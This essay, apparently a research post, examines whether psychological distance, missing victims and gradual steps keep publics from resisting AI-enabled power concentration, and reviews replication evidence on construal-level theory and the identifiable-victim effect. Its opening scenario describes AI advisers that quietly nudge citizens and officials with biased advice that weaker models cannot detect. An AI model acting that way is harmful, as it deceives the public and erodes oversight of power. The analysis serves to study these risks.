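# Do publics fail to react to abstract, gradual threats to their freedom? Psychological distance and AI-enabled power concentration

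## What is the worry about threats that have no victim and no clear moment?

AI-enabled power concentration means that a small group gains vast, unchecked power over everyone else through its control of advanced AI. People might not mobilize against this through protests, strikes, boycotts, lobbying or votes against the officials responsible, even though almost everyone would lose by it. Power might change hands without any event that people could recognise as the loss of their freedom, and without a victim they could point to.

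*Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile by Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a fictional scenario to show what this could look like. In 2029, a US company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. AI capabilities then improve very fast, and competitors, including some in China, follow within months. The US government fears that China will overtake it and merges all American AI development into a classified programme under an Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers.

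By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue, and unemployment is rising. The president proposes to block a merger of Apex and its rival Paradox AI that would put 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems under one owner. The council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese lead if he blocks it, and his proposal "dies quietly". Citizens who ask their AI advisers about the merger get persuasive arguments for it, mostly from products that Apex or Paradox built. By 2035 the US economy has tripled. The executives' systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members learn. The executives could seize the council outright, "but they don't need to", because "thousands of subtle nudges" already give them the decisions they want.

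The story contains no soldiers and no cancelled election. Some people lose their jobs to automation, but their grievance is about work, and nothing in their situation points to the people who now run the council. The closest thing to an event is the president's attempt to block the merger, and the public could have seen only a failed proposal.

The public in the scenario stays calm partly because it is deceived. Apex and Paradox control the channels through which people learn about the world, and the technical traces of bias are too subtle for weaker models to detect. This deception is a major reason Hadshar doubts that people would resist. She expects voters, civil society and the media to fight hard for the power they have, as long as they can tell what is going on. A more pessimistic argument, based on claims about human psychology and collective action, is that even with honest news,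 most people might not react to a series of board seats, procurement contracts and risk assessments, each with a respectable reason behind it.

### Three routes to concentrated power

80,000 Hours distinguishes three routes to concentrated power, which could combine. In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize control of existing institutions, for example by commanding military systems that obey one person and not the law. Economic forces could make the owners of AI rich enough to sway or bypass governments, while governments depend less and less on taxing human workers. In epistemic interference, most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interest, either because others deliberately manipulate them or because events move too fast.

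The field has no settled view of which route to concentrated power matters most. In *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post that accompanied her article, Hadshar reports that some people mainly fear the head of an AI company, others a head of state, and others economic incentives that would give power to a few people who never sought it. She also found surprisingly little analysis of how epistemic interference would work in practice. Opinions differ on the end state too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a single country, company or person holds almost all global power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar allowed for a milder one, in which a fairly broad set of organisations holds power, and elections continue but decide little.

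The public would notice a coup with automated weapons more easily than a slow shift in who pays for government, because a coup happens at a definite moment and everyone can recognise it as a seizure of power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their systems internally, describes how a company could also gain power unintentionally, with no plot for anyone to expose. In this scenario, governments come to rely on the company's AI for critical operations, and the company gradually displaces democratic institutions as the place where society makes its decisions.

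Public resistance is one of the existing checks on power, and AI could weaken it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that the implicit threat of unrest now forces states to respond to their people, but that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and shut it down before it exerts any pressure. Workers whose labour has lost its value would also have nothing to withhold in a strike. A public that reacts strongly but late could therefore find that protests and strikes no longer work.

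### Diffuse threats and Olson's argument

A diffuse threat is a harm spread thinly over many people, with no single victim, place or date. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha develops a closely related idea for AI, separating harm to an individual, harm to a group (the sum of what its members suffer) and harm to society. Her example is a biased facial recognition system. It wrongs the people it misidentifies, but everyone, including people who never encounter it, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Damage to the democratic process or the rule of law is also a harm to society. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes her as saying that such harm is less tangible and harder to measure than an oil leak or a burning forest, that it usually builds up through repetition, and that it often becomes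 apparent only later.

Smuha is concerned with law, particularly legal systems that rely on individuals to complain. She gives three reasons why people may not. They often don't notice the harm, because AI systems and their uses are opaque (she calls this the knowledge gap problem). Those who do notice may find their own share of the harm too small to justify a challenge (the threshold problem). And some accept the practice in exchange for a personal benefit, which weakens the case of anyone who wants to object on their behalf (the egocentrism problem). All three reasons apply fairly easily to politics as well.

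The economist Mancur Olson had given the threshold problem a more general form decades earlier. His book *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) examined when people who share an interest will contribute to pursuing it, and his later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), restates the reasoning using the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports. If the tariff passes, every farmer gets the higher price, whether or not he paid dues to the lobby for it. One farmer's dues are also very unlikely to determine whether the tariff passes, so a rational, self-interested farmer keeps his money. If all the farmers reason this way, the lobby never forms.

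A person gains from taking part in collective action only if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *b* is what success is worth to that person, *c* is the cost to them of taking part, and *p* is how much one more participant raises the chance of success. For example, if stopping some measure is worth $10,000 to each of a million people, and a day of protest costs each of them $100, the group would gain $10 billion at a cost of $100 million if everyone turned out and succeeded. But each person gains from protesting only if doing so raises the chance of success by more than one percentage point, which it almost never will in a crowd of that size. When a harm is spread thinly, *b* is small, but the problem remains even when each person has a great deal to lose, because a large public makes *p* small.

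Small groups find it easier to act together because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. A member who acts alone gets a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Olson therefore expected a few large firms to lobby effectively while consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed stayed unorganised. By his reasoning, the executives in the Apex story have two advantages, since they are few and the gains go to them, while the losses fall on everybody else. He described one way large groups could still organise, which he called selective incentives. These are rewards only for those who contribute or penalties only for those who don't, such as a union's control over who may work in a plant or the cheap insurance that comes with membership of a farm organisation.

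Olson's logic applies equally to a military coup, where one more protester also changes very little. It explains why any large public starts from a low level of action, but not why a diffuse threat would meet less resistance than an obvious one.

### Noticing, caring, acting, acting in time

A public response can fail at four stages. People may not notice the threat, may notice it but not care much, may care but do nothing, or may act too late to change the outcome. The management scholars Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman similarly divided leaders' failure to prevent foreseeable disasters into recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation, as West reports in *Best In Brief*. The stages overlap. In Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman asked whether people who brush off bad news have failed to notice it or have noticed and not acted, and thought the answer often lies "somewhere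 in the middle".

Venezuela illustrates how hard it can be to tell the stages apart. *How Democracies Die*, by the political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt, cites a 2011 survey in which 51% of Venezuelans rated their country 8 or higher on a ten-point scale of democracy. By then Hugo Chávez's government had packed the Supreme Court, closed a major television station and abolished presidential term limits. Levitsky and Ziblatt take this as a sign that people do not immediately realise what is happening. The figure could equally reflect supporters who knew about these measures and thought them democratic. In *Alarm or Caution?*, Somer and McCoy (2026) study how people defend democracies against elected governments that erode them. They observe that such governments often present their measures as cleansing a corrupt establishment, and that supporters applaud.

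In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines voters who fail to care. Candidates compete over state handouts, a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment, and voters "are happy to go along with this because they're getting rich". Chile in 1973 is a clearer example of a public failing to act. President Allende spoke on national radio while the armed forces were taking over, and hoped that his many supporters would come out to defend democracy. They did not, even though jets bombing the presidential palace made the moment clear. Fear may well explain why.

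A bad outcome is weak evidence that the public failed to respond, because people can react early and in large numbers and still lose. In Venezuela, Chávez's opponents acted early. Somer and McCoy describe a coup attempt, a general strike and mass protests in 2002 and 2003, all of which failed to remove him, and later election boycotts that helped his party gain complete control of the legislature. In 2015, about a decade and a half after Chávez first came to power, the opposition parties coordinated their candidates and won a legislative supermajority. Two years later, a new single-party assembly usurped the powers of Congress.

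### The argument in five premises

The pessimistic case can now take an explicit form:

1. A diffuse threat to freedom feels distant, and people think of it in abstract terms.
2. Distance and abstraction weaken concern and action.
3. Without an identifiable victim, sympathy and anger stay weak.
4. Small steps escape notice and give people no shared signal to act.
5. Nothing else supplies the missing trigger.

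*Conclusion:* the public response to such a threat fails or comes too late.

The argument combines several literatures. Its two claims about distance draw on social psychology, mainly construal-level theory, which links how far away something feels to how abstractly people think of it. Distance here covers time, space, social closeness and likelihood. Concern and action need separate evidence, because a person can worry about something for years without acting. In two experiments, *The As-If Machine* (2026) used personalised AI simulations to make long-term policy risks feel closer, and found that the simulations changed policy attitudes less reliably than they changed how close the risks felt.

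The claim about victims comes from research on charitable giving and helping, where psychologists have reported an identifiable-victim effect, a tendency to help one specific person more readily than anonymous or statistical victims. It seems intuitive that the effect might extend to politics. Somer and McCoy compare two disputes in which the US Democratic Party had to decide whether to force a government shutdown. In March 2025, when the complaints were about dismissed federal workers, closed agencies and unspent appropriations, the party's Senate leader cooperated with the Republicans. In January 2026, after immigration officers had killed two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis, the party quickly united behind a shutdown threat. But ten months of other events separated the two decisions, and Somer and McCoy themselves attribute the change partly to the passage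 of time.

The claim about small steps comes from political scientists who study democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government. Levitsky and Ziblatt write that when no single moment marks a regime's move into dictatorship, "nothing may set off society's alarm bells", and that people who do protest may seem to be exaggerating. In Turkey's 2010 referendum, for example, the government put 26 constitutional amendments to the vote as one package. Most of them extended civil liberties and social rights, but several made it easier to pack the courts with loyalists. The court amendments were groundwork actions, measures that make a later seizure of power possible without being one themselves. Many democrats voted for the package under the motto "Insufficient but Yes".

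Some of these voters saw no imminent danger. Others, whom Somer and McCoy call strategic alarmists, suspected the government's intentions but voted yes anyway, because they expected a no vote to harden the government and alienate its supporters. Some also knew from polls that most of the public did not share their fears. These people noticed the threat and cared about it, but they had no assurance that enough others saw it too. The premise about small steps therefore contains two claims, one about what each person perceives and one about what people know of each other, and evidence for the first does not establish the second.

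The argument depends most on its last premise, which has no literature of its own. Distance, a lack of victims and small steps would each make a response weaker or slower, but a weaker response may still be enough. Failure follows only if nothing makes up the difference. A leak or scandal could do so, as could an opposition party that turns a technical measure into a cause, a union or newspaper that keeps pressing the issue, or anger over lost jobs that comes to be directed at the people in charge. The conclusion would fail if such triggers turned out to occur regularly and in time, whereas it could hold without the premise about victims because the other obstacles would remain.

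## Does distance make a threat feel abstract?

The pessimistic argument starts from the premise that a diffuse threat to freedom feels distant and that people think of it abstractly. The usual support for linking distance to abstraction is construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. A construal is a person's mental representation of something, and its level is how abstract it is. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) measure distance from the self, here and now. The theory predicts that people think more abstractly about something that is farther away in time, in space, socially (it concerns people unlike oneself) or in likelihood (it may never happen).

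Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues tested this prediction in 78 laboratories in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026). They illustrate it with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and celebrating a couple's love, but by the day before, the guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

According to the theory, this happens because general features change less over distance than details do. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary defending the theory against the 2026 test, restates this point. In the year before a wedding, the hotel and a guest's wardrobe may change, but the couple will still be marrying for much the same reason. Someone who knows little about a distant event can still rely on its general features, so it makes sense to think about those first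 and the details later.

A diffuse threat need not be distant on all four dimensions. The merger in the Apex scenario happens in the citizens' own country, in their own time, and affects people like themselves. But its consequence, the loss of control over their government, would come years later and might never come. Time and likelihood therefore matter most to the argument. Spatial and social distance matter more for people watching a similar process in another country.

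### How psychologists measure abstraction

The most widely used measure of abstraction is the Behavior Identification Form, a list of 25 mostly everyday acts that Vallacher and Wegner introduced in 1989. People choose between two descriptions of each act, such as "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house" for "locking a door". The first counts as concrete because it describes how the act is done, and the second counts as abstract because it gives the reason for doing it. A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose.

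In 1998 Liberman and Trope gave 19 of these acts to 32 participants. Some imagined doing them tomorrow and the others next year. The "next year" group chose more abstract descriptions, with an effect size of d = 0.92, which is large by the usual standards. In 2006 Fujita and colleagues ran a similar experiment on distance in space with 68 students at a university in New York City. The students imagined having moved to an apartment just outside either New York, less than 3 miles away, or Los Angeles, more than 3,000 miles away. They then chose descriptions for 13 acts in the new home. Those who imagined living near Los Angeles chose more abstract descriptions, with d = 0.55.

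Both estimates were very imprecise because the samples were small. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.66 for the experiment on time and from 0.06 to 1.03 for the one on space, so the data were compatible with anything from a very small effect to a huge one. Small samples were normal in this field. Calderon and colleagues report that the median experiment on distance and abstraction had 70 participants, and that the median study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.68.

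### The 2026 test

Calderon and colleagues repeated both experiments using the original materials, adjusted for computers and for each laboratory's location. They found no suitable original experiment for social distance or likelihood, so they adapted the same two designs. Their study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before they collected data. The 11,775 participants came from 27 countries and regions, and each was randomly assigned to one of the four experiments.

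| Distance | Near and far versions | Original d | 2026 d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | tomorrow / next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | home city / distant city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Likelihood | 95% / 5% chance of having to help a friend move | new design | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
| Social | a person similar / dissimilar to oneself | new design | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |

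A positive number means that people thought more abstractly about the distant version, as the theory predicts. Only the effect of time was positive and distinguishable from zero, and it was about an eleventh the size of the original effect. People who imagined doing the 19 acts next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions on average, compared with 9.09 for those who imagined doing them tomorrow. If scores follow a bell curve, the original effect of 0.92 means that a random member of the "next year" group would give more abstract answers than a random member of the "tomorrow" group about 74% of the time. With the smaller effect of 0.08, this falls to about 52%.

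A flaw in the questionnaire produced a result for social distance that clearly contradicted the theory. Participants imagined either someone much like themselves or someone quite different. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, might read about Hannah, who is 26 and shares several of her interests, or about Paul, who is 44 and shares none of them. On average, participants chose 10.60 abstract descriptions out of 25 for the similar person and 9.28 for the dissimilar one.

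But the abstract descriptions also tend to sound nicer. When Calderon and colleagues asked separate groups to rate how positive the descriptions were (their valence), the "why" options scored considerably higher (d = 0.75 when raters compared the two options for each act directly). Participants apparently described someone like themselves in kinder terms, which were usually the abstract ones, so Hannah's higher score did not mean that they thought about her more abstractly.

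To correct for this, the researchers used the valence ratings to estimate the effect of distance if both descriptions of an act were equally pleasant. The effect of social distance then fell to 0.006, practically zero. The same correction raised the effect of distance in time to 0.12, slightly strengthening the evidence for the theory. A reviewer had warned of the problem before the study began, but the team had checked data from an earlier experiment on social distance and wrongly concluded that the problem was minor.

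### What the theory's defenders object to

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* objects that the 2026 test included many inattentive participants and some who answered in a language that was not their own. It also argues that some translations lost the meaning of the original materials, that the manipulations of distance were confusing, weak or confounded with valence, and that the manipulation checks did not test what was actually manipulated.

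Inattention was a problem, as about 17% of participants, and over 21% in the experiment on time, failed a question about the scenario they had just read. Excluding them left the estimate for time at 0.08, although its confidence interval now just included zero. Inattention on this scale also could not hide a large effect. If the true effect were 0.92 and the inattentive fifth showed no effect, the average would still be roughly 0.7.

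The objection about language is harder to assess. The laboratories worked in 15 languages and checked each translation by having independent translators turn it back into English. Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that effects differed by country or language, and results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance. If bad translations had spoiled the test in some places, the effects should have been visibly larger elsewhere. This comparison is less informative about individual participants who struggled with the language of their own laboratory.

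The complaint about weak manipulations is not very convincing for time, because "tomorrow" and "next year" are the same words that Liberman and Trope used in 1998. It is more convincing for space, since few countries are wide enough to have a city 3,000 miles away. In Gothenburg the distant city was Kiruna, over 1,200 kilometres north. People still rated the far versions as much more distant than the near ones (from d = 0.98 for time to 1.98 for likelihood). The people who gave these ratings had taken part in a different one of the four experiments, which may be what the commentary objects to. Calderon and colleagues did this so that the ratings would not depend on people's memory of their own scenario. Laboratories whose participants perceived a bigger difference in distance did not find bigger effects on abstraction.

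The commentary also reports a reanalysis of some of the 2026 data and a new replication study, both of which show an effect of distance in time. It cites other recent studies with large samples and plans registered in advance. This evidence makes it more likely that distance in time has some effect, as the 2026 results already suggested. The two sides disagree more about how large that effect is and whether the other three distances have any effect.

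The questionnaire is also arguably too narrow. Calderon and colleagues had tried five computer-based measures of abstraction, and only this one worked as intended. Scores changed strongly (d = 1.42) when they directly told people to think in abstract or concrete terms, so the questionnaire can detect a change in thinking. But it covers only the difference between "why" and "how", whereas the theory also counts thinking in broader categories as abstract. In the experiment on time, five of the 19 acts showed a clear effect in the predicted direction, and five showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. *A case study for optimizing research paradigms* proposes a more sensitive test, with a refined measure and each person responding to both near and distant events. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary on the 2026 test, also raises questions about design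 and measurement, and suggests using the results to revise the theory instead of declaring it a success or failure.

Other attempts to replicate this research have mostly failed too. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) repeated two experiments on likelihood, with 115 and 120 participants instead of the original 20 and 34, and found no effect in either. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, repeated 20 randomly selected published studies with samples two and a half times as large, and 19 failed to replicate. Random selection avoids the suspicion that critics picked the weakest studies.

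Older studies look much more favourable to the idea that distance makes things feel abstract. A meta-analysis of them by Soderberg and colleagues (2015) found a medium-sized effect. But journals publish positive findings more readily than negative ones, which can bias a meta-analysis. When Maier and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data with methods that correct for this bias, the estimate fell to nearly zero. They also found far more positive results than studies of this size should have produced.

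Current evidence suggests that distance in time makes people think slightly more abstractly, and that the other three distances may have no effect. An effect of around 0.1 is too small to explain why a whole public would treat a threat to its freedom as an abstraction. The evidence is also indirect, because the experiments concern acts such as painting a room or brushing one's teeth. Most of the participants in 2026 were young, with an average age under 22. "Voting" is one of the 25 acts on the form, but Liberman and Trope left it out because they thought it didn't suit their sample.

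The first premise could still be partly true for a different reason. People might think abstractly about even near threats to freedom, because those threats concern institutions and rules. The independence of the courts, for example, is still an abstract subject the day before a vote on it. The failed replications don't count against this possibility, because they tested only whether distance causes abstraction. But if it is right, making the threat feel closer would do little to make it concrete, and the argument would still need evidence that abstract thinking makes people less likely to act.

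### Would an abstract threat leave people passive?

Construal-level theory does not straightforwardly predict that distance would make a threat feel abstract. Liberman and Trope's 1998 paper is about "feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future decisions". Desirability is how much a person values an outcome, and feasibility is how easy it is to achieve. According to the theory, people deciding about distant things give more weight to desirability, including their values and purposes, and less to feasibility, including practical obstacles.

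Freedom is an abstract value, so under this theory, someone thinking about losing it in ten years should give a lot of weight to freedom itself and little to the trouble of defending it. In terms of Olson's condition for taking part in collective action, the benefit *b* would seem larger and the cost *c* smaller. The theory could therefore predict that people defend freedom more strongly when the threat is distant, which is the opposite of the pessimistic argument's premise.

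A pessimist could reply that the threat and the response to it are at different distances. The loss of freedom may be ten years away, but the protest is on Saturday, and going means giving up a day's pay and perhaps facing the police. People considering a protest a year away would mostly think about the cause and say they support it. On the morning of the protest, they would think about practical matters such as the bus and the weather. The theory would then predict strong support in opinion polls and poor turnout in the streets, which is a plausible way for a public to fail to react. But this argument still relies on distance having a substantial effect on how people think, and the 2026 test gives little reason to believe it does.

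Abstract thinking could also bring the wrong value to mind. The purpose of the Apex merger is to stay ahead of China, and a citizen who considers only that purpose may well approve. The danger is in a detail, the amount of computing power one owner would control. In Turkey's 2010 referendum, too, the risk was in the details of a package with an appealing purpose. Even if abstract thinking leads people to rely more on their values, they may think of security or prosperity rather than freedom, and whoever proposes a measure has some influence over which one they think of.

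The direct evidence on moral values is mixed. Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when the acts were psychologically distant. This fits the idea that distance strengthens the influence of values. Gong and Medin (2012) ran a series of replications and came to the opposite conclusion. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) tried to resolve the disagreement with four larger studies, reported in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. They found that distance in time had no systematic effect on moral judgement, while social distance had the effect that Eyal and colleagues had reported.

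Some of these studies changed how abstractly people thought without changing the distance, by having them think about either how or why people do things. Gong and Medin point out in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)* that these studies had consistent results, with the more concrete "how" thinking leading to harsher condemnation. This is evidence against the optimistic idea that abstract thinking makes people defend their values more firmly. It gives the pessimist some support, since people may be less outraged by an abuse of power when they think about it in general terms. But the studies measured what people thought of immoral acts, and people who judge an act harshly may still not protest or change their vote.

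Distance might also weaken people's response without making anything more abstract. Someone may care less about a loss ten years from now simply because it is far off or may never happen. The meta-analysis by Soderberg and colleagues found medium-sized effects of distance on judgements and behaviour as well as on abstraction. Calderon and colleagues ask how a change in abstraction that is very small at best could produce such effects, and they encourage researchers to look for other explanations.

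The effects on judgement and behaviour may be less solid than they looked. *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation* (McCarthy and colleagues, 2018) repeated, in several laboratories, an earlier study of how abstract thinking shapes people's impressions of others. Calderon and colleagues list it among the replications that found either no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. The second premise, that distance and abstraction weaken concern and action, therefore needs separate evidence, such as studies that change how distant climate change feels and then measure what people are willing to do about it.

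## Do people need a named victim before they care?

A threat to freedom might also fail to move people because it has no victim they can picture. This premise of the pessimistic argument goes back to *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), an essay by the economist Thomas Schelling on what societies pay to prevent deaths. Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, and expected strangers to send a flood of small donations. He then imagined that, without a sales tax, a state's hospitals would get slightly worse and a few more patients would die. He thought hardly anyone would grieve over those deaths or offer to pay to prevent them. He wrote that the death of a particular person evokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", but that most of this disappears when the death is statistical, meaning that nobody knows who will die.

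The standard real example is Jessica McClure, an 18-month-old who fell down a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent over $700,000, which could have saved many more children if spent on preventive health care. But a trapped toddler differs from a statistic in many ways, so we can't tell from her case which difference led people to give.

### A victim without a name

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tried to isolate the effect of identifying a victim. Any description of a victim also gives people information they may respond to, such as her age. The researchers therefore revealed nothing about the victim and varied only whether the victim had already been chosen.

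In the first experiment, 76 students received $10 each in tokens, and half then lost the money by drawing a card marked "LOSE". Those who had kept their tokens could share them with one of the losers. Some drew their loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned whose number it was. Those who drew the number first gave $3.42 on average, and the others gave $2.12.

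The second experiment took place at Pittsburgh's airport, shopping centres and other public places, with 234 people who had just earned $5 for a survey. They read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes, which described four families and asked for money towards a house for one of them. People gave an average of $2.93 when the letter said the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 when it said the charity had yet to choose, although neither version said which family would get the house. The effect was about 0.26 standard deviations and just reached statistical significance, compared with about 0.6 in the laboratory experiment.

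If this result holds, people may react weakly to a diffuse threat partly because its victims haven't been chosen yet, and not only because they have no names or faces. When a government gains the power to silence its critics, years may pass before anyone knows which critics it will silence. News that officials had drawn up a list could then provoke a stronger reaction than the power itself, even if the names stayed secret. Small and Loewenstein suspected that people feel more for a definite victim, but they had no evidence of it. When they showed the two letters to another 42 students, they found similar levels of sympathy and responsibility for the family in both cases.

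### Rokia and the millions

The best-known experiment used much more vivid material. For *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each to complete a survey, then invited them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Some saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read that she faced severe hunger. Others read statistics, such as that more than 11 million people in Ethiopia needed food immediately. People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.83, compared with $1.17 for those who read the statistics.

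Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson reduced donations for Rokia to $1.36 but hardly changed what people gave after reading the figures ($1.26). In another experiment, with 159 people, Rokia's story raised $2.38 per person on its own but only $1.43 when combined with the figures. Small and colleagues concluded that thinking deliberately reduces sympathy for an individual without creating any for a large group. This would be a problem for political campaigners, who often argue that one person's mistreatment matters because millions of others could suffer the same.

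Even in this study, the evidence about sympathy was weak. Participants rated how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt, and these ratings did not differ significantly between Rokia's story and the figures. But the ratings predicted donations somewhat better among people who read about Rokia without the lesson, a result Small and colleagues call suggestive.

Rokia also differed from the figures in that she was an identified child, she was one person rather than millions, and her letter promised that the money would go to her. Five dollars might visibly help one girl but would do little for 11 million people. In a further experiment, Small and colleagues had people either do arithmetic or describe their feelings before reading about Rokia or the figures. Arithmetic reduced donations for Rokia but didn't change donations after the figures. This suggests that the number of victims was not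 the whole explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of identifying a victim from the effect of presenting only one.

If a government dismisses 30 judges in one day, newspapers can identify them all by name and photograph, but there is no single victim. Kogut and Ritov tested the effects of identifying victims and of having only one victim separately in 2005, with over a hundred Israeli students. The students read about either one sick child or eight sick children in need of an expensive drug, with or without names, ages and a picture. Identification made the students willing to give more only when there was a single child. If the same were true in politics, a newspaper would make readers care more by profiling one judge than by printing all 30 names.

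### Does the effect survive replication?

Later research makes the effect look much weaker. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 studies found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them, equivalent to d = 0.10, which is half of what psychologists usually call a small effect. The correlation averaged 0.10 in studies that identified a single victim and −0.09 in studies that identified a group, so identifying a group may have reduced help slightly.

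The effect was distinguishable from zero mainly when the victim was a photographed child in poverty who was not to blame for it. But only the number of identified victims made a statistically significant difference to the size of the effect, so the apparent influence of the other characteristics could be due to chance.

Even 0.05 may be too high, because Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the data with methods that correct for journals' tendency to publish positive findings and got an estimate of 0.002. They also repeated two of the Rokia experiments with hypothetical donations. Whether participants read about an identified victim explained essentially none of the variation in how much they offered, and the upper end of the confidence interval was 0.3%. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this attempt as failed in its entry on *Sympathy and callousness*.

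*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated Kogut and Ritov's experiment with 2,003 Americans recruited online. Participants imagined having just earned $5 and chose how much of it to give. They offered about $3 on average, whether they read about one child or eight, with or without names and a picture. The combined effect of showing a single victim and identifying them explained 6.2% of the variation in the original study and none in the new one. Gilad Feldman, who took part in both replications, wrote in a signed peer review that he had come to this literature "hoping to find a solid phenomenon" and had changed his mind. He also asked researchers to separate identification from the number of victims.

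Majumder and colleagues asked about hypothetical donations, which was a fair test of Kogut and Ritov's result because the original experiment also used them. After excluding some participants under rules set in advance, they had 1,835, enough to detect an effect far smaller than the original. Their study is therefore good evidence that names and pictures barely change how much Americans online say they would give.

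The evidence against the Rokia result is less direct because the original participants had five real dollar bills, while the Majumder study asked about imaginary gifts. An imaginary gift costs nothing, and people may engage less emotionally with an imaginary request, as Small and Loewenstein noted in 2003. Many participants in the Majumder study offered the full $5, so they could not have given more to an identified child. In the 2016 meta-analysis, studies of actual donations had an average correlation of 0.08, so real money might reveal a small effect. But one of the largest studies in that analysis, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

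These donation experiments also give every participant a description to read, so they can't test whether a named victim helps people notice a threat in the first place. In ordinary life, editors choose which stories to print, and readers choose which of those to read. The media followed Jessica McClure's story for two days until rescuers reached her, whereas children who die of common diseases rarely make the news. A named victim might therefore help people notice a threat even if the name doesn't make them care more once they have noticed it.

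The claim that people need a named victim before they care therefore has little support left. But the replications do not show that people respond well to large, anonymous harms. Participants offered no more to save eight children than to save one. If political concern works the same way, people may care about a harm to millions, but not much more than about a harm to a few.

### Is a threatened citizen like a charity donor?

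Charity is an imperfect model for political resistance. A donor helps a stranger, while a citizen who is losing her say in government is one of the victims, so she can object without pitying anyone. But she faces Olson's collective action problem, which Rokia's donors largely avoided because five dollars can feed a child for a while regardless of what others do.

Political victims are also more controversial than hungry children. Majumder and colleagues gave some of the sick children Russian names and nationality, and their American participants offered less to them than to identified American children (d = −0.24), and less than to children they knew nothing about. Identifying a victim can therefore reduce support if it marks the victim as an outsider. A government that dismisses a judge or arrests a journalist will usually try to make the person seem like an outsider by presenting them as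 corrupt, foreign or partisan. Renee Good and Alex Pretti, whose deaths in Minneapolis preceded the Democrats' shutdown threat, were American citizens, which may have made it harder to dismiss them as outsiders.

Research on actual campaigns gives the pessimist better evidence than the donation experiments do. In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied international campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. They argue that campaigns are most effective when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short, clear chain of causes shows who is to blame. A torturer, for example, is obviously responsible for torture. Activists also persuaded many people to blame the World Bank for the damage from projects it funded directly, but they had more difficulty persuading people to blame the International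 Monetary Fund for hunger in poor countries, because more steps lay between its decisions and the harm.

The Apex scenario has neither feature. Nobody suffers a physical injury, and the chain of blame runs from the executives to the design of an AI system, to the advice it gives, and then to the votes of council members who believe they are making up their own minds. An honest journalist could explain all this, but the explanation would be too long for a slogan.

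Keck and Sikkink found that campaigns for legal equality of opportunity could also succeed, such as those for women's suffrage and against apartheid. A law that excludes people from power can therefore provoke outrage even when there are no physical injuries to show. But Keck and Sikkink note that apartheid attracted more international concern than severe racial inequality in Brazil, where no law required it. The Apex scenario is more like Brazil, because every citizen keeps an equal vote while the votes decide less and less. Campaigners would find it much easier to oppose a law that took the vote away from half the population.

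The claim is based on case studies rather than experiments, and many of the campaigns had to win over foreigners who had nothing personal at stake. People defending their own institutions may need less persuading. Large crowds have also protested over issues as abstract as a court's powers, so an injured victim can't be a strict requirement.

### Privacy and the missing bodies

Legal scholars have had a similar dispute about privacy. In 2006 Daniel Solove published a taxonomy of privacy problems, which included surveillance and the combining of scattered facts about a person. Ann Bartow responded in *A Feeling of Unease About Privacy Law* (2006) that his account was too dry to convey how privacy violations affect people. She complained that it had too much legal doctrine and not enough "dead bodies". She thought people would not take privacy seriously if the worst consequence described was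 a feeling of unease.

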